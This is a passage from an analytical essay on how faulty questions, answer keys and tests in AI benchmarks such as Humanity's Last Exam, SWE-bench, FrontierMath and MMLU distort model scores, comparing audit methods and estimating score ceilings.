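There are arguments both for flagging a question on one dissent and for going by majority vote. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports several cases in which one reviewer confirmed the answer from a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Flagging on one dissent would throw out these sound questions. But the dissenter can just as well be the one who knows the decisive paper, and then a majority vote would keep a wrong key. The benchmark paper also reports that some answers come from contributors'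 own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check so far and covers all 2,500 questions. The team worked at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also tested on the exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution separately, while several models answered each question eight times to show where people and models disagreed most. In-house experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty ones, which led to 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved.

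The 73 percent figure overstates how much of the exam is faulty. Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only when they had evidence that it was sound, because they considered it worse to keep a bad question than to lose a good one. Their 1,143 repairs also include questions where only the written solution was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. Many of the 689 unresolved questions are in engineering, physics and the humanities, where the experts often couldn't determine whether a question was sound.

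Some of the repairs are open to dispute. One question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each word fragment. Test-takers must give the share of fragments accepted when both models are the same. The original key gave a value below 1, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the experiment might well defend the original answer.

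They then ran models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original and revised versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
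| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26 percent of the gain on the repaired questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, this suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty problem or answer that the experts could fix, well above the exam makers' own figure of 15.4 percent.

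Every model also did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole, by less than a point for Gemini 3 Pro and by 14 points for Grok 4.1. The selection procedure would produce this pattern, because it screened out easy questions unless their answer keys were wrong. But the unresolved questions may also still be lowering the overall scores, and the experts saw answers proposed by models while making repairs, which could have pulled some new keys toward the answers models tend to give.

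### Two coding benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers per problem. The 500 problems that passed became SWE-bench Verified. When progress on the new set slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, OpenAI re-examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

Another team checked every fault that the reviewing engineers reported. A fault counted only if it made the problem extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. By that standard, 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) were faulty. In 49 of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description never mentioned, and in 26 they checked for extra features. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

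The 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full set. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500 problems, and some of those may have strict tests that o3 happened to satisfy. Tests that are too weak would be especially hard to find this way, because they make problems easier to pass and the audit excluded problems that o3 always passed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the project's code then ran tests and examined failed attempts at the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers judged each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249,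 or 34.1 percent.

One of the broken tasks asks for code that turns the entries of a table of contents into Markdown, a plain-text format. The instructions specify the spacing character by character. Their example has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the instructions exactly will fail on every run, however capable it is.

Most of the difference between the two counts seems to come from "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete work pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, while the agent-assisted review gave it to 4.1 percent. Without these tasks, the totals would be about 24.7 and 23.3 percent, although the comparison is rough because a task can have several faults. The two reviews thus found nearly the same share of tasks whose tests reject correct work.

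The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. But they read only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would call an ordinary task broken. Mixing in some of the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag would have made it possible to estimate that rate, and might also have revealed faults the filter missed.

### Comparing the rates

| Benchmark | Items people checked | Who checked them | Faulty among those checked | Share of the whole benchmark |
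|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 flagged by software | 5 crowd workers each | 54% | at least 5.8% |
| MMLU | 5,700 at random | 14 experts in total | over 9% | about 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, makers' audit | 200 sampled | students, then authors and organisers | 15.4% disagreement | about 15% |
| Same exam, FutureHouse | biology and chemistry answers | people with AI analysis | about 29% | no estimate |
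| Same exam, peer review | biology, chemistry and health subset | several experts | 18%, or 25% if one dissent counts | no estimate |
| Same exam, 2026 revision | all 2,500 | expert teams with AI help | 46% repaired, 28% unresolved | same |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | at least 6 engineers each | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents | 286 flagged by software | AI agents and a researcher | 70% | at least 27.4% |
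| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 flagged by software | 5 engineers each | 87% | at least 34.1% |

The fourth column is a poor guide to which benchmark is worst because it depends heavily on how suspicious the items already looked. The last column is more comparable, but its "at least" figures count only faults that the filter or the model's failures revealed. These figures are also true minimums only if the reviewers were right about the items they called faulty. If the reviewers were too strict, the true rate could be lower.

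Checking only the items that models fail takes little work, and small projects do it too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, checked a multiple-choice key by hand only if no more than one model had matched it. The study found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. This method misses wrong keys that several models reproduce. Those errors distort comparisons between models more than the ones it catches, because they give models credit for the mistake.

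Random samples avoid this problem but require experts to read many more questions for each fault they find. At MMLU's overall fault rate, an expert has to read about 15 questions to find a faulty one, compared with fewer than two of the problems that o3 struggled with. This is probably why audits of difficult benchmarks, where a single item can take an engineer hours, have mostly started with problems that models failed.

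Some auditors also correct the items, as Vendrow and colleagues did for several older benchmarks and Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Gema and colleagues left the MMLU answer keys unchanged and only marked the faulty questions.

### Questions on which people disagree

Five or six readers have usually decided whether an item is sound. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, has 100 human labels for each of about 4,500 items from three language benchmarks. In two of the benchmarks, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

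Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, used these labels to study the mistakes of Llama 3.1 405B on MNLI, one of the sentence benchmarks. They read 40 items on which the model's answer did not match the key, and in all 40 the right answer was to some extent open to interpretation. On one item, which depended on an unstated attitude toward Cuba, 31 of the 100 people had given the same answer as the model. In another case, the model's answer matched that of the majority but not the key. The model was also marked correct for an answer that most people had rejected.

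Forty items is a small sample, and Madaan and colleagues did not read a matching set of items that the model had passed, many of which may also be ambiguous. But across the larger dataset, they found that models matched the majority label less often when people disagreed more, so ambiguity seems to account for many of the remaining failures.

A hundred labels also show how unreliable a small panel can be. Suppose 60 percent of competent readers prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. A panel of five will give B the majority 32 percent of the time, and a panel of 100 only about 2 percent of the time. Two careful audits with five readers each could therefore disagree about the same item without either making a mistake. Extra readers would settle which answer is more popular, but the item would still have two defensible answers. Whether it counts as faulty depends on how much agreement the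 auditors require, and requiring 60 percent will produce a much lower fault rate than requiring 90 percent.

Ambiguous items don't lower every model's score by the same amount, either. If the key for this item is A, a model that answers like a randomly chosen competent reader will pass it 60 percent of the time, while one that has learned to predict the majority answer can pass it every time.

### From a fault rate to a ceiling

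If correct solutions failed all 82 faulty problems, the score ceiling on SWE-bench Verified would be 83.6 percent. But OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen some of them in training.

For SWE-Bench Pro, the same subtraction would give a ceiling of 66 percent on the engineers' count and 73 percent on the agent-assisted one. Both are too low because they subtract tasks with weak tests, which correct work can still pass. Those tasks raise the floor instead, by letting some incorrect work pass. Subtracting only the other broken tasks puts the ceiling at about 75 to 77 percent. A model has scored 80.3 percent, so models must be passing some of those tasks too.

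The revision of Humanity's Last Exam allows a rough estimate of how often correct work passes a faulty question. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2 scored 14.4 percent with the original wording and keys and 52.5 percent with the new ones. If all of its original passes came from correct work, then correct work passed these questions about 27 or 28 percent of the time before the repairs. With about 26 percent of the exam's questions faulty, the ceiling for GPT-5.2 would be about 81 percent, compared with the 74 percent found by subtracting the faulty share from 100. The same calculation gives 78 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

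These ceilings are probably too high. Some of the original passes must have come from luck or from wrong work that matched a wrong key, and the calculation treats all 689 unresolved questions as sound. If correct work fails on a third of those, the ceiling drops by about another nine points.

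## Finding faulty items from the answers of many models

Most expert audits of hard benchmarks started from items that models failed, but a failure alone doesn't show whether an item is faulty or just hard. The pattern of answers across many models is more informative. On a sound item, strong models pass more often than weak ones. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the right answer and get marked wrong, while weak models, which guess more, sometimes match the key by luck. Software can search for this reversal in results that evaluators already have.

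### Items on which stronger models do worse

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran such a search on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Three are multiple-choice: GPQA Diamond and versions of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or four replies to a prompt. Developers use these to test reward models, which score other models' replies during training.

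Their statistical model extends the Rasch model with three more numbers per item. The chance that a model's answer matches the key is

lower limit + (upper limit − lower limit) × S(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

where S is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The lower limit allows for guessing. The upper limit is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key, so it should be close to 1 on a sound item and low on a mislabelled one.

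Wrong answer keys would distort estimates of the models' ability, so Land and Bikel first estimated ability from 16,300 items on which results broadly followed the overall ranking. They then held those estimates fixed and fitted 19,164 items one at a time. Ranking items by the fitted upper limit worked fairly well, but almost two thirds of the values were above 0.999, and the fitting sometimes converged on a poor solution. So they fitted each item twice more, once with the upper limit fixed at 1, which makes the curve rise with ability, and once with it fixed at 0, which makes the curve fall.

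Their indicator is the difference in average log-likelihood per model between these two fits. A positive value means the falling curve explains the answers better. Over 114 models, a value of 0.05 adds up to 5.7, which makes the observed answers about 300 times as probable under the falling curve as under the other. The evidence is weaker than this ratio suggests, because related models often give the same answers.

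The indicator flagged 874 items, about 5 percent of those fitted. As a check, GPT-5.4 read several models' arguments for the answer key and for the leading alternative, then classified each item. It classified 81 percent of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. In the top 200, ranked without subjective items, it classified 95 percent as mislabelled.

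These percentages measure agreement with a language model, not with people. Land and Bikel themselves read every item with an indicator above 0.05, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 identified many real faults but sometimes favored the answer key when both answers were acceptable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Removing it barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that most of the models share.

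Even by GPT-5.4's labels, the indicator found only a little over half of the faulty items. It flagged about 710 of them and missed about 550, or 3 percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items. A much simpler rule, which counts how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the answer key, did almost as well near the top of the list, where 91.5 percent of its first 200 items were mislabelled.

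The method also can't use items that every model fails, because they don't distinguish strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel read the 27 such items and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective.

False alarms are harder to rule out. The indicator was positive for six GPQA questions, whose keys Land and Bikel assumed were right because experts had written and checked them. They attribute this to weak models guessing at random and strong models choosing the same plausible wrong option, a pattern that can't be distinguished from a wrong key using the answers alone.

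### Copied errors and learned errors

Benchmark builders often reuse older items along with their errors. One problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve. The original answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, turned the problem into a ten-option question with 198.7 as the key. JudgeBench, a preference benchmark, reused that key, so it labels a reply of 198.7 as better than a reply of 202.7, although both are wrong.

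One bad label can also produce several bad items. RM-Bench, for example, shows each pair of replies in several styles, from a short summary to formatted text. In four variants of a problem about fractions, the reply labeled as better miscopies the expression in its first line.

RM-Bench's design also produces faulty items. Its hard chat items pair a short correct reply with a long one that contains a planted error, to test whether a model prefers style to substance. But the short reply is sometimes useless. In one item, the user requests a program that finds the common elements of two lists. The reply labeled better only restates the task in one sentence, while the reply labeled worse is a working program. The indicator flagged 32 percent of the hard chat items.

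Most reward models did not systematically agree with the wrong labels. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with the label on 78 percent of the flagged preference items, compared with 38 percent for its peers. If 5 percent of a benchmark's items had wrong labels, a 40-point advantage on those items would add two points to a model's overall score, even if the model were no better at judging responses.

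Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's 40 million training pairs came from public preference datasets and may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. They couldn't test either explanation because the training data is not public. The effect did not appear on the multiple-choice benchmarks, which suggests it is specific to preference data.

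### Agents that read the task and its tests

An unusual pattern of answers doesn't show what is wrong with an item, and finding one requires answers from many models. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect the items directly. They audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which they took from recent model releases and papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. For large benchmarks, they audited only a sample, often 200 tasks.

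One agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task keeps its instructions, tests, reference solution and environment. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks for conflicts between these files. Under its guidelines, it must imagine five experienced developers who see only the instructions, and judge whether most of them would write a solution that passes the tests. A fault is minor if an expert could work around it with some effort. It is major if even an expert could not supply what is missing, or if the tests or answer key don't fit the task. The agent must cite the files that support each finding. An audit costs about 60 cents per task.

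The agent found major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1 percent. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety and alignment. Individual benchmarks can differ greatly from the overall figure. For example, the agent flagged 115 of 116 tasks in one safety benchmark and none of 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

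For several prominent benchmarks, there is a human figure to compare:

| Benchmark | Tasks the agent audited | Tasks with major faults | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | at least 16.4% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | at least 34.1% (OpenAI's engineers) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 5.6% | 20% (maintainers' fixes) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 27.4% | about 15% (makers' audit) |

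On the coding benchmarks, the agent flagged far fewer tasks than people did. Part of the gap probably comes from stricter definitions, since the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 also fixed small problems, and the agent reported minor faults in a further 21 percent of that benchmark. The agent also only read files in this audit, and some faults show up only when a program runs. When Wang and colleagues also gave it records of earlier attempts at the tasks on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks with major faults rose by 8.5 percentage points on average.

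They checked the findings in several ways. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently published fixes for 21 faults. With access to recorded attempts, the agent found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. One task is to run an old version of Windows in an emulator, a program that imitates another computer, with a way to control the keyboard from outside. The tests check for that control at one exact file path that the instructions never mention. The agent also flagged both SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI described as examples when it stopped using the benchmark.

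People then reviewed 56 of the major findings from the file-only audit. They fully confirmed 73 percent of them, and at least partly confirmed 91 percent. In one confirmed case, the answer key to an art question lists a royal palace as the place for which Fra Angelico painted an Annunciation. He painted it for a convent in Florence, so a model that recognises the picture is marked wrong.

If only 73 percent of the tasks with major findings were faulty, the overall rate would fall from 25.7 to about 19 percent. This adjustment is very rough, because the reviewers saw findings from only 12 prominent benchmarks, and some tasks have more than one finding. Faults that the agent missed would raise the rate.

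### When language models disagree with the key

An older method is to ask language models each question and check the items where their answer differs from the key. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues tried this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) on four datasets from TRUE, a collection for testing whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave each item to four language models with four different prompts and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent".

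The researchers tested 160 items from each dataset. The models' averaged answer differed from the key on 17.5 to 39.4 percent of the items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then labelled every disputed item without seeing the key or the models' answer. They concluded that the key was wrong on 6.2 to 21.2 percent of all items.

Across the four datasets, the key was wrong in a little under half of the disputes, and the models were wrong in the rest. But when the models put more than 95 percent probability on an answer that differed from the key, the key was wrong more than two thirds of the time.

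The corrections changed the ranking of models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent, and it moved from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the team had trained on other items from the same datasets, fell from second place to eighth. It may have learned the same labelling mistakes that the corrections removed from the test.

### Mistakes that auditors and models share

The TRUE study also shows a weakness of the method. Its labels have only two values, and the researchers kept the original key whenever the models agreed with it. Every correction therefore changed a key to the models' averaged answer, so that answer's accuracy could only rise, and it went from about 72 to about 85 percent. The researchers had good grounds for the individual corrections, but they never looked for wrong keys that the models agreed with, and correcting those would have lowered the score.

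The same problem affects agents and AI-assisted reviews, such as OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro and Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath. If an AI auditor makes the same mistake as the models it helps to grade, it may report a correct answer key as wrong. Changing the key would then give those models credit for their mistake. An auditor from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

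In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent after the researchers shuffled answers between questions. Some of this agreement must come from wrong keys, because two models that both choose the right answer are then both marked wrong, so the figures are an upper estimate of how often the models share a real mistake.

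Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models each know the right answer to 90 percent of the questions. An auditor flags a question when both models choose the same option and it differs from the key. If the models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the auditor finds about 40 of the wrong keys and raises three false alarms. If instead each model is wrong half the time when the other is wrong, and they choose the same wrong option in 70 percent of those cases, the auditor finds about as many wrong keys but raises 33 false alarms.

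On 134 of the MMStar questions, every readable model answer gave the same option, which differed from the answer key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions "candidates" until people have reviewed them.

Human review removes false alarms most reliably when the reviewers don't know what the model answered, as in the TRUE study. Even then reviewers can disagree, and the two researchers' agreement had a kappa of only 0.49 before they discussed their differences. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the reviewers judged cases that the agent had already written up, which may have made the reviewers easier to persuade.

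Evidence from outside the models is stronger. The original answer to the hawk problem doesn't depend on any model's output, and neither does a test that rejects a working program. The Terminal-Bench fixes are similarly useful because the maintainers wrote them without seeing the agent's findings.

An auditor that reads records of earlier attempts could also be too quick to attribute a failed attempt to a faulty task. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing its findings with the results of those attempts. On most of the benchmarks they audited both with and without the records, the audit with records flagged about as many tasks that the agent had passed as the file-only audit did, or more, so it wasn't simply relabelling failures as faults. But removing flagged tasks raises scores whenever models fail them more often than the rest, even if the tasks are sound. Average scores on SWE-bench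 Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 rose by almost ten points when the team removed every flagged task, including those with minor faults that an expert could work around.

These checks all miss wrong keys that both models and auditors accept. Nahum and colleagues note that a model trained to the point of memorising a dataset will tend to repeat the dataset's errors, which would hide them from this kind of search. To find such errors, people have to read items on which the models agree with the key, as the experts who checked a random sample of MMLU did.

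## The same models scored again on corrected items

Scoring the same model on the original items and then on corrected ones shows how much faulty items lower its score. This measures the effect more directly than counting faulty items, because models pass some of them anyway. Two projects allow this comparison. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, whose problems can take a specialist hours or days, and Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen older benchmarks, many of them at school level.

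### FrontierMath's fault rate

The original FrontierMath had 350 problems: 300 in Tiers 1 to 3, which ranged from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, usually a large integer or a complicated expression. A model that only guessed would score close to zero.

At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected faults in only 2 percent, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) assumed 10 percent to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. Version 2 came out on 12 June, with the changes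 listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026):

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". abvx's commentary *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct ideas wrongly transferred into the checking code. One such error can make every correct answer fail. The early estimates were probably low because checking such a problem properly takes nearly as long as solving it.

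### Marking old answers again and running models again

Epoch AI had already corrected two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, after finding faults while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model versions that gained a pass. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch needed new answers. It re-ran only models that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected problem. GPT-5.2 Pro gained a pass on both problems, which raised its score on the 48 private problems by about four percentage points.

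Rescoring stored answers changes only the marking, while a new run also adds random variation and any change in test conditions. On the same Tier 1 to 3 problems, GPT-5 scored 25 percent under Epoch AI's usual limit on text length and 29 percent under a limit ten times as high. Gemini 3 Pro lost six points on Tier 4 because calls to the model kept failing on three problems. Version 2 changed problem statements as well as answer keys, so at least some of its scores for older models had to come from new runs.

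### Scores before and after

Scores rose across the board in version 2 and the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI. Figures for the same system on both versions appear in Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that compiles results from several places. It has Tier 4 scores for two systems, GPT-5.5 and Google's AI co-mathematician:

| System | Old score | New score | Old logit | New logit | Shift |
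|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | −0.60 | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 75.6% | −0.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

If models improve by one logit a year, each shift equals more than a year of progress. Each new score has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance could explain the difference between the shifts. The co-mathematician's old run also had no limit on computing power, unlike the runs of other models.

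The simple ceiling model predicts a different pattern, in which the stronger system's logit rises more because the ceiling had lowered it more. The old scores correspond to 17 and 23 passes on the 48 private problems, of which Version 2 changed at most 19. Suppose it changed exactly 19, and that both systems had failed all the faulty ones. Their pass rates on the 29 sound problems would then be 17/29, or 59 percent, and 23/29, or 79 percent. The logits would rise by 0.95 for GPT-5.5 and 1.43 for the co-mathematician.

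The same calculation raises weaker models' scores by less. Gemini 3 Pro would go from 19 to 31 percent, a shift of 0.67 logits. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on the old Tier 4. That score would rise to 62 percent, a shift of 1.00 logits. A forecaster therefore can't correct an old trend by adding the same number of logits to every score.

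The co-mathematician's new score is close to the predicted 79 percent, while GPT-5.5's is far above the predicted 59 percent. GPT-5.5's new score corresponds to 29 passes out of 40, which would mean one of the 41 private problems went unscored. It gained 12 passes, and Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. If the corrections explain the whole gain, GPT-5.5 must have failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, although it had solved only about 59 percent of the unchanged problems. The co-mathematician needed to solve only eight of the 12.

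One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5's second run was luckier or had better settings. Another is how the faults were found. abvx writes that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of them. If reviewers checked problems where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the key, the faults they confirmed would mostly be in problems it had solved, and it would pass nearly all of these after correction. Even if every correction were right, the new score would still favour GPT-5.5, because faults in problems it can't solve are harder to find.

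### Problems that had looked out of reach

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve with enough attempts. The best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 had scored 29 percent. Together, 127 runs of various models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57 percent. Gains shrank as runs were added; for GPT-5, a second run added 5.4 points, and going from 16 runs to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated these gains and concluded that even unlimited runs of all these models would solve less than 70 percent. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to faulty problems and judged that the other 20 were probably out of reach.

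The audit suggests a different split. Version 2 left between 162 and 172 of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, depending on how many of the ten public ones were faulty. If models had never passed a faulty problem, the 165 they had solved would include nearly all the sound ones. They probably did pass some faulty problems, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. But for 20 percent of the set to have been sound and too hard for the models, they would need to have passed more than two in five of the faulty problems at least once.

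Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no run had solved and let GPT-5 try each one 100 more times, but it solved none. Epoch concluded that there weren't many more problems GPT-5 could solve with more attempts, and noted that the test couldn't distinguish a small chance of success from none. Wrong answer keys would also produce this result, so when gains from repeated runs level off, that is poor evidence of how hard the remaining problems are until someone has checked them.

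The same analysis cited an Epoch AI projection that scores would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI measured GPT-5.4 Pro at 50 percent on the old Tiers 1 to 3. If correct answers to faulty problems were always marked wrong, the highest possible score was about 57 percent, and at a score of 50 percent the logit of the raw score was rising only a quarter as fast as the logit of the share of sound problems solved. To reach 70 percent, a model would have had to solve every sound problem and get credit for about three in ten of the faulty ones.

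On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4 in June 2026, so the projection came true on the new problems. The rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent to 87 percent is 1.9 logits, but it compares different models on different items. Dividing the 50 percent by the 57 percent ceiling gives nearly the same score as Fable 5's, which would mean no progress between the two models. More likely, correct answers still earned credit on some of the faulty problems, so the old ceiling was higher than 57 percent.

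The correction can't explain all the recent gains. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored below 10 percent on Tier 4 in early 2026. Even if it had failed every faulty problem, its pass rate on the sound ones would have been below 17 percent, compared with 88 percent for Fable 5.

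### Fifteen older benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues built "platinum" benchmarks, on which a score of 100 percent is meant to be attainable. They took fifteen older benchmarks, sampling randomly from the larger ones, and gave each question to several leading models. They then read every question that at least one model had failed, corrected wrong answer keys, and deleted badly written questions. For reading comprehension, where one answer can be worded in many ways, they also expanded the list of accepted answers.

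Vendrow and colleagues started with 3,662 questions and kept 3,000. More than half of the deletions, 352, came from VQA v2.0, a set of questions about photographs. One asked whether a baby was wearing socks, which the picture didn't show. In the other fourteen sets, they deleted 310 of 3,062 questions and changed the key for 26. The three program-generated logic sets lost only nine of their 600 questions.

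Two of the fault rates in the paper's text are lower than its counts imply. The text gives 5 percent for GSM8K, but Vendrow and colleagues deleted 26 of the 300 questions and changed the key for one, which makes 9 percent. The text also mentions problems with "up to 30%" of reading comprehension questions, but in SQuAD2.0, where some questions deliberately have no answer in the passage, the team deleted 86 of 250 and changed four keys, which makes 36 percent. The counts are more reliable because they match the sizes of the cleaned sets.

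The team tested 24 models that were available in January 2025. For four of the benchmarks, the average number of errors per model changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Average errors, original | Average errors, cleaned | Shift in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 0.59 |
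| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 90 of 250 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 1.51 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 0.08 |

SVAMP and GSM8K had almost the same share of faulty questions, but the faults lowered model scores by about 4.8 points on SVAMP and only 1.6 on GSM8K. Models on average gave the stored answer to roughly 22 of the 27 faulty GSM8K questions. They may have interpreted the questions as their authors intended, or the answers may have been in their training data. For these models, the GSM8K ceiling was around 98 percent. Subtracting the faulty share from 100 gives 91 percent, which is below their average score of 96.6 percent before cleaning.

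### Whether the last failures are noise

Some developers have left GSM8K out of recent model announcements, in line with the common view that the last failures on a saturated benchmark are noise. Results on the cleaned sets partly support that view. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks with before-and-after figures, faulty items caused more than half of the errors, and on three sets they caused at least 90 percent. A developer who chose between two models by their last few points on those sets would mostly have been comparing how the models happened to score on faulty items.

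On other sets, most of the errors were the models' own mistakes. Faulty questions caused 10 percent of the errors on Winograd WSC and only 5 percent on MMLU's high-school mathematics. On the 268 mathematics questions without faults, Llama 3.1 405B made 28 errors and OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, made one. Retiring that benchmark because of label noise would have hidden a large difference between the two models.

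Some of the real failures were on very easy questions. In one, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink", and the model has to decide whether "it" means the pen or the coffee. Most of the models got this wrong, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.

Vendrow and colleagues also wrote new questions to test two patterns they had noticed, so bad labels in the old benchmarks can't explain the mistakes models made on them. Asked which of two events in a text happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up quotients that were already whole numbers. In one case it calculated that 4,422 students at six to a bus need exactly 737 buses, then answered 738.

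Whether noise accounts for most failures therefore depends on the benchmark and on how strong the models are. As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of their failures. The error counts from January 2025 describe models that are now old, so noise probably accounts for a larger share of a current model's failures on the original sets.

The choice between retiring GSM8K and using the cleaned version also depends on what the score is for. Retiring it loses little for someone who wants to know what new things the best models can do, but the cleaned version is needed to tell whether a model fails once in 50 questions or once in 500. Forecasters who work in logits also need the cleaned version.

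But cleaning alone can't extend the scale very far. At its highest setting, o1 made no errors on four of the six mathematics sets, so its logit on those sets is infinite. The smallest of these has 100 questions, and a perfect score on it is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

### When a correction raises scores for the wrong reason

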